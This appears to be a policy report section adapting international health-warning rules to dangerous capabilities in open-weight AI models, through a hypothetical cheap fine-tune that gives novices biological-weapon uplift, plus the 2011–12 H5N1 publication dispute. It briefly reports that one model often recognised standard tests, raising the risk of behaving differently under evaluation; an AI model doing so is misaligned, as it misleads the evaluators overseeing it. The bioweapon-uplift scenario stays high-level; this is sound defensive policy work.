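The calculations support two levels of warning. A coordinator could send a quiet alert to a few defenders after the first check and escalate after the second. If the first alert asked a DNA-synthesis company only to recheck its screening, a false alarm would take up a few days of staff time. A false alarm would do far more harm if governments responded by restricting trade with the developer's country, as they restricted travel from southern Africa over Omicron.

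### A body that others would trust

No existing body is an obvious choice to receive the reports. Gomez and colleagues note that spotting the same behaviour in several companies' models would probably require a central body with data from all of them. Companies have been reluctant to share such data with one another, partly because they fear losing trade secrets or breaking competition law.

A body's powers also affect what people report to it. An agency that can order changes to a company's security, as Ortega proposes, can do more with a report, but the company may be more reluctant to send one. The clearing house proposal describes placement within an institute that did not regulate anyone as an advantage. International aviation separates accident investigation from blame for the same reason. That approach needs some adjustment for models with published weights, because the person who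 finds a problem is often an outsider who has no licence to lose but may fear a lawsuit from the developer.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government would see an office run by the other as impartial, however well run it was. An international body would look fairer, but it would need testers, secure systems and the consent of governments that would rather keep the information to themselves. It would also need to know which countries could act on a warning. Under the International Health Regulations, countries report every year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators, so WHO has some idea before an outbreak of which countries will need help. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar reporting form for AI, covering subjects such as trained staff and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Countries would be grading themselves, and a government might not want to reveal publicly how poorly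 it is defended.

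## The health rules applied to one hazard in downloadable weights

No government is known to have warned other governments about a biological-weapons capability in a model with downloadable weights, so the health rules can be applied only to a hypothetical case.

In this example, a university laboratory in country A downloads a popular open-weight model from a company in country B. Before release, the company tested the model and found that it gave novices little help with biological weapons. The laboratory fine-tunes the model for about $3,000, then runs a trial using a harmless microbe in place of a dangerous one. With the altered model's help, 12 of 20 volunteers with no training in biology complete a difficult procedure that a weapon-maker would have to master, compared with 2 of 20 using a search engine. People in nearly every country hold copies of the original weights, and as far as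 anyone knows, nobody else has altered one in this way. On a Monday morning, the laboratory tells A's government.

### Trigger: new questions and a short list

A's officials might start with Annex 2, the flowchart for deciding which events to report to WHO. Its first question, as the Government of Canada words it, is whether the public impact of the event is serious. There has been no impact so far, so the officials would have to ask instead how serious it could be if someone used the capability.

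The question about international spread has the opposite problem. The answer is always yes, because a published model has already crossed most borders. Two yeses are enough to require notification, so a government would have to report a model just for being unexpectedly good at chess. The answer to the question about travel and trade restrictions would depend more on the rivalry between A and B than on the danger.

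A version for weights could ask three things:

1. If someone used this capability, could it kill many people or shut down services they depend on?
2. Does it go well beyond what public models could do when governments were last warned?
3. Has it become much cheaper or easier to obtain?

A government would have to notify if it answered yes to the question about harm and to at least one of the other two. A's officials can answer yes to all three.

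The comparison with the last warning is meant to catch slow progress. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well. That is a fair question for one company deciding on one release, but a series of small steps can pass it every time. Suppose governments get a warning when the best open model scores 40 on an agreed test, and later models score 44, 49 and 55. If "well beyond" means ten points, the model that scores 55 is well beyond the one that prompted the warning, even though no model is well beyond its predecessor.

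GLM-5.3 would probably have been notifiable under these questions because it wrote attack code much better than earlier open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro probably would not have been, since stronger open models were already available.

Annex 2 also lists diseases, such as smallpox, for which even a single case must be notified. The list works because a laboratory can check a patient against WHO's case definition for each disease. An AI list would need equally firm definitions. One entry could be a controlled trial in which a public model, altered or not, enables untrained people to complete a key step in making an agent that could cause an epidemic. The trial in A meets that definition, so A would have to notify without working through the questions. Gomez and colleagues' proposed condition for immediate escalation, help with a CBRN weapon, has the same purpose.

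High scores on written biology tests are weaker evidence. They would fit better on a list of results that officials must always assess but need not always report. The chart has such a list for diseases, including cholera, in a box that Bahrain's Ministry of Health reproduces.

People can misapply even good questions. In the test by Haustein and colleagues, focal points tended to report too much. Agreement with the experts was higher among those who used the flowchart more often, but 69% of respondents had used it less than once a month or not at all in the past year. Officials handling AI reports would start with no experience, so they would need practice cases before a real one.

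### Who has to report

Article 6 of the Regulations obliges a country to notify WHO of events within its own territory. A company trained this model in B, a laboratory altered a copy in A, a website in another country may host the files, and other copies are around the world. Governments A and B each have a reasonable argument for leaving the notification to the other. B can truthfully say that nothing has happened there, and A can say that its trial used a harmless microbe and that the danger comes from a foreign product.

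Article 9.2, on dangers abroad, comes closer, and its 24-hour deadline starts when the country receives the evidence. Contaminated goods are the most similar thing to a model that it covers, but Article 1 defines goods as "tangible products", which excludes a downloaded file.

The duty also applies only "as far as practicable". When the United States accepted the Regulations, it said in an attached note that it would not consider a notification practical if it undermined the ability of US armed forces to operate effectively. Iran objected to the American conditions. A similar note attached to an AI agreement could let a country stay silent about the capabilities that other countries most need to hear about.

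The wording of the EU's health rules would work better here. An AI rule modelled on them could require any government that receives credible evidence about a public model to give notice within 24 hours of receiving it, wherever the model came from. A would then have until Tuesday morning.

The laboratory also needs a reason to speak up, since B's company might sue it. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks, so that warnings arrive early enough to act on.

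A has less to lose than South Africa had when it reported Omicron, because any restrictions would probably fall on B. That makes A more willing to report, but also makes its report easier to distrust. *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek launched V4, the US State Department sent a cable telling all its embassies and consulates to warn foreign governments about models derived from American ones. The cable named DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. It shows that a large country already has a channel to almost every government, and why a ministry warned about B's model might take the warning for another move in a trade dispute.

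It is less obvious where A should send its notification. Article 6 requires WHO to inform the International Atomic Energy Agency immediately when a notification falls within that agency's field, so a country with a radiation accident only has to notify WHO. WHO has no equivalent body to inform about an AI model. WHO could pass on the biological part of the warning, but someone else would have to test the model.

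### Verification: a second laboratory

A laboratory in country C can check the finding without waiting for B's government to confirm it. The laboratory can download the same files and test them without the company's consent, as CAISI could with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two laboratories can compare hashes to make sure they started with identical copies. Ideally, C is not a close ally of A.

Repeating the test is hazardous because C's laboratory has to fine-tune the model itself, which creates another dangerous copy. If A also sends its training examples, one stolen laptop could give somebody the whole method. A could describe only the kind of examples it used and let C's laboratory write its own. This would reveal less and make the second test more independent. But if C finds nothing, nobody will know whether A was wrong or C's fine-tuning was poor. A would then have to share its examples, preferably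 by inviting C's researchers to work in A on a computer with no internet connection.

Both laboratories should use only harmless microbes. They would be checking a step that someone can learn from the model, which does not require making anything that could hurt people.

The second test is worth this trouble because few of the reports will describe a real capability. Suppose a body receives 200 reports a year, of which 5 are real, and a laboratory's test is right 90% of the time for both real and false reports.

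| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 5 | 195 | 2.5% |
| Pass one test | 4.5 | 19.5 | 19% |
| Pass a second, independent test | 4.05 | 1.95 | 68% |

Before any test, there is one real report for every 39 false ones. The test passes 90% of real reports and 10% of false ones, so each pass multiplies the odds that a report is real by nine. The odds rise from 1 to 39 before testing to 9 to 39 after one pass and 81 to 39 after two. A third independent test would raise the share of real reports among those that pass to about 95%, but the three tests together would reject more than a quarter of the real reports.

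The 68% figure assumes that the two laboratories make separate mistakes. If C repeats all of A's mistakes, the same 24 reports pass again and the share that are real stays at 19%. If half of the first test's false alarms come from a flaw that both laboratories share, about ten false reports pass again because of that flaw, along with about one of the other false reports. Four real reports also pass, so the share that are real is only about 27%, and most of the benefit of the second test is lost.

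Laboratories can easily make the same mistakes if they share published question sets, software for running the model, or assumptions about what novices find hard. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments lean too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that supposedly can't be learned from written instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If they are right, two laboratories that assume novices will fail at the practical work could both dismiss a real danger. The model itself can also cause a shared error. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro often recognised some standard tests, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could mislead every laboratory that uses that test.

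C's laboratory should therefore use a different method. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than an exact repeat. If A ran a trial with volunteers, C could ask experienced biologists to judge the model's advice without knowing which answers came from the altered copy.

### Decision: when a warning is worth sending

C's test might take two weeks, and A has to decide what to do in the meantime. A warning is worth sending if the good it would do if true, multiplied by the chance that it is true, exceeds the downsides of sending it.

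Suppose that a correct warning would prevent $20 million of harm on average. A quiet notice to a few laboratories and DNA-synthesis companies costs them $1 million in staff time, so it is worth sending if the chance that the warning is correct exceeds 5%. A public alert costs $10 million, including the disruption it causes and the harm done by attackers it tips off, so the chance must exceed 50%. After A's test, the chance is 19%, which justifies only the quiet notice. If C confirms the finding, the chance rises to 68%, which also justifies the public alert.

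The sums of money are made up, and nobody could estimate the real ones well. An epidemic could do so much damage that even a small chance of one would justify a public alert. But another false alarm does more harm if readers have already seen several, because they may ignore the next alert. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that different kinds of message need different amounts of evidence.

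For an outbreak, WHO's Director-General would make this decision, but nobody holds a similar post for AI. A could send the quiet notice itself, but if it issued the public alert alone, B would probably treat it as an accusation. A standing panel of testers from several countries would be more credible, provided its chair could send the quiet notice before the panel met. Tedros did something similar when he declared the 2026 Ebola emergency before convening his committee.

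### Distribution: a message in parts

If the case meets the always-notify definition, every government should get something on Tuesday, before C has finished. The notice to focal points might read:

> This is our first notice. Please act within seven days. After inexpensive further training, the open-weight model [name and version] can help people with no training in biology do work needed for a biological weapon. One laboratory has found this and another is checking it. We know of no misuse. Please ask companies in your country that make custom DNA to recheck their screening. Please also confirm by Wednesday that you have received this notice. We will send the next notice a week from Friday, whatever the other laboratory has found by then.

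It leaves out the biological agent, the step that the model helps with, the training examples and the questions that the volunteers asked. Other recipients need different facts:

| Recipient | What the message tells them | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratories | Exact files, settings, kind of training examples, results | The examples themselves, unless a repeat fails |
| DNA-synthesis companies | Which kinds of order to recheck | The model and how to alter it |
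| Websites that host models | The files, and how to recognise copies altered in the same way | The biology |
| The public, if C confirms | That the danger exists, what governments are doing, when to expect news | The agent, the step and the training method |

A DNA company can recheck its orders without knowing which model prompted the request, and a website can remove a file without knowing any biology. Each recipient therefore learns only part of the method. The workshop participants similarly favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping details for trusted technical bodies. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, some also wanted the details each body received to depend on its security clearance or legal duties.

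Whether to name the model is a harder choice. A ministry needs the name to find out whether its own hospitals or universities run the model, but attackers can use it to identify which files to alter. A notice to almost 200 governments will probably leak within days, so A should include the name and assume it will become public.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Health officials have already tried to warn about a biological danger while leaving out the sensitive parts. H5N1 is a bird-flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread this way among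 mammals. Health agencies needed to know that it could, but the teams' papers also included the method for making it do so.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers in the autumn of 2011. It agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the conclusions without the methods or the specific mutations. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December 2011, the US National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, announced that the government was setting up a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

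Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that *Nature* and *Science*, the journals concerned, had agreed in principle to cut the papers if the government provided such a system. No such system existed. The security scholar John Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and realised the government would need one, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

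In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. In February, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, and let them read the full and cut versions under tight security. They concluded that the plan would not work in the time available. Nobody had settled who would qualify for the details, who would decide, or how to deliver them. The details would be hard to keep secret because the laboratories that could use them were spread around the world. The methods were also well known, and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication, once officials had reviewed the safety questions and explained the research to the public.

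On 30 March the board reversed its position after reading revised papers and hearing a classified briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and easily spread. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less if they saw the United States as holding back information useful for public health. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They doubted it would help much in the near future, because surveillance laboratories couldn't detect such a virus before it had spread. Both papers came out in full in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

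The whole board, including the dissenters, still saw a "critical need" for a controlled way to share such information. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reported that Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, had also urged officials to create one for future use. The plan failed largely because officials tried to build an access system in a few weeks, while two finished papers were waiting. A list of approved laboratories, a secure channel and rules for using them would take years to agree on, so governments would need to start before anyone finds a capability like the one in A.

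A more recent warning went better because the people who could fix the problem were few enough to contact directly and trust with details. A team led by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI to redesign hazardous proteins, and found that the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies missed thousands of the variants. The team worked with others in the industry on a fix. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) describes the fix but omits the most sensitive data, and a biosecurity organisation decides who may see them. The fix still missed a small fraction of the more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

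A's notice to DNA companies resembles this second case, and its notice to nearly 200 governments resembles the bird-flu plan. Anything truly sensitive should therefore go only to the short lists of recipients.

Secrecy would also protect less in A's case than it might have for H5N1. The altered viruses stayed in guarded laboratories, so a would-be attacker who read a redacted paper would still have had to make the virus. Anyone can download B's model, and fine-tuning is a standard technique. Once people know that the alteration is possible, a skilled group might need only weeks to work out how to do it. A should use those weeks to get the DNA companies' screening checked.

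A's laboratory might also need an export licence to send its training examples to C, and applying for one could easily take longer than the test. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get such a licence before sending his revised paper abroad.

### Follow-up

After notifying WHO, a country must keep sending it details that include case definitions as well as case counts, according to *risk assessment*, a page from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. A can supply a definition by stating exactly which test result counts as confirming the capability. This would keep laboratories from running different tests and arguing about the results.

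A can't count cases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that it is hard to learn how far open models have spread, how people use them and what effects that use has. A can more easily count responses. By Wednesday evening, it might have confirmations from 150 governments and could start telephoning the others. A week later, it could ask how many DNA companies had rechecked their screening. These figures would show where the warning had failed to arrive, though not whether an attacker was at work.

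If C confirms the finding, the panel can issue the public alert. If C finds nothing even with A's own examples, everyone who received the first notice should get an equally prominent correction. Companies that have spent a week rechecking orders will want an explanation, and an honest correction makes them more likely to respond next time.

Whether A should keep its altered copy depends on how defenders might use it. The experts who met in Geneva saw no point in destroying the altered flu viruses, because researchers could still learn from them. The case for keeping altered weights is weaker, since A can recreate them for $3,000 if it keeps the training examples. But a screening company may want to test its software against the model's advice, so A could reasonably keep one copy offline until the tests are done.

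The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall released weights, so the warning has no natural end. Under the Regulations, WHO can issue temporary recommendations for emergencies and standing recommendations for specific continuing risks. The panel could likewise replace the alert after a few months with standing advice, such as keeping the stricter DNA screening in place.

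The panel would then need a rule for sending another alert. Gomez and colleagues address a similar problem with ongoing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of users. If the harm itself triggered an alert, the alert would always be active, so they propose responding to abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, as banks do with fraud losses. For B's model, the panel could send a new alert if someone found a way to make the alteration for $30, if another public model gave the same help without any alteration, or if police found the model on a suspect's computer.

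B's company can also try to make its next model safer by leaving harmful material out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes research showing that this makes a model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Hospitals and universities could switch to the new version, but an attacker would keep using the old one.

### If a warned government wants the capability

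A's notice will reach governments that may want to use what it describes. When NSABB members explained their original advice on the flu papers, they listed governments alongside individuals and organisations as possible misusers. Almost every country has joined the treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors to check that they comply.

For this capability, the notice would probably help a hostile state very little. A government with a secret weapons programme already employs trained biologists, and A's finding is about novices. The notice also leaves out the training examples. A notice about a hacking capability is a more serious problem, because even a state with expert hackers can use a model that finds flaws faster than they do. Software maintainers should therefore hear first and, if possible, have a patch ready before a notice with any detail goes to every government.

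A government is more likely to learn of a capability early and tell nobody. A's intelligence service might hear of the finding before any foreign ministry does and ask for a few months to study it. The US National Security Agency reportedly wants a "first look" at cryptographic discoveries by American AI companies. A's laboratory could make such a delay harder by sending its report to C's laboratory and A's government at the same time. A's government would then know that someone abroad also had the finding, much as South Africa's ministers knew that Botswana's Omicron sequences were already public.

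B poses a smaller version of the same problem. WHO lets an affected country see an entry before posting it, and B could fairly ask for a chance to correct mistakes about its own company's model. But if B heard several days before everyone else, it could use that time to study the capability or to discredit the laboratory. A could send B the first notice at the same time as all the other governments, and show it the text of any public alert 24 hours before publication.

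### What carries over

The table sorts the main parts of the health systems by how well they suit the invented case and lists a real case next to each part.

| Part of the health systems | Use for downloadable weights | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Offices that answer at all hours | Transfers | DeepSeek V4 Pro: the findings reached officials mainly through the press |
| Telling all governments together | Transfers, with sensitive details kept for short lists | Cryptography findings: the United States chose who heard early |
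| Clear instructions and an urgency label | Transfers | RSV: doctors got numbered steps and doses |
| Acting on unofficial reports | Transfers | Wuhan: WHO learned of the outbreak online |
| Standing recommendations | Transfers | GLM-5.3: the weights remain available |
| The four questions | Needs changing, because spread is always a yes | GLM-5.3 and V4 Pro: only one went well beyond earlier open models |
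| The always-notify list | Needs changing, with a test result as the case definition | gpt-oss: OpenAI had to set its own threshold |
| The duty to report dangers abroad | Needs changing, to cover files and any credible evidence | GLM-5.3: American and Japanese bodies tested a Chinese model |
| A single public alarm | Needs changing, by adding a quieter level | Wuhan: a divided committee meant no alarm |
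| Notification by the country where the event occurs | Fails, because weights are in many countries | Omicron: South Africa could at least report its own cases |
| Verification by asking the government | Fails, but a second laboratory can replace it | Ebola in 2026: WHO had to wait for local authorities |
| Recalling the product | Fails | Heparin: manufacturers could recall it |
| Restrictions on the country of origin | Fails, because existing copies stay in use | Omicron: the variant was already spreading in England |
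| Declaring the danger over | Fails for the capability, though a particular defence can be finished | H5N1: the methods stayed public after 2012 |
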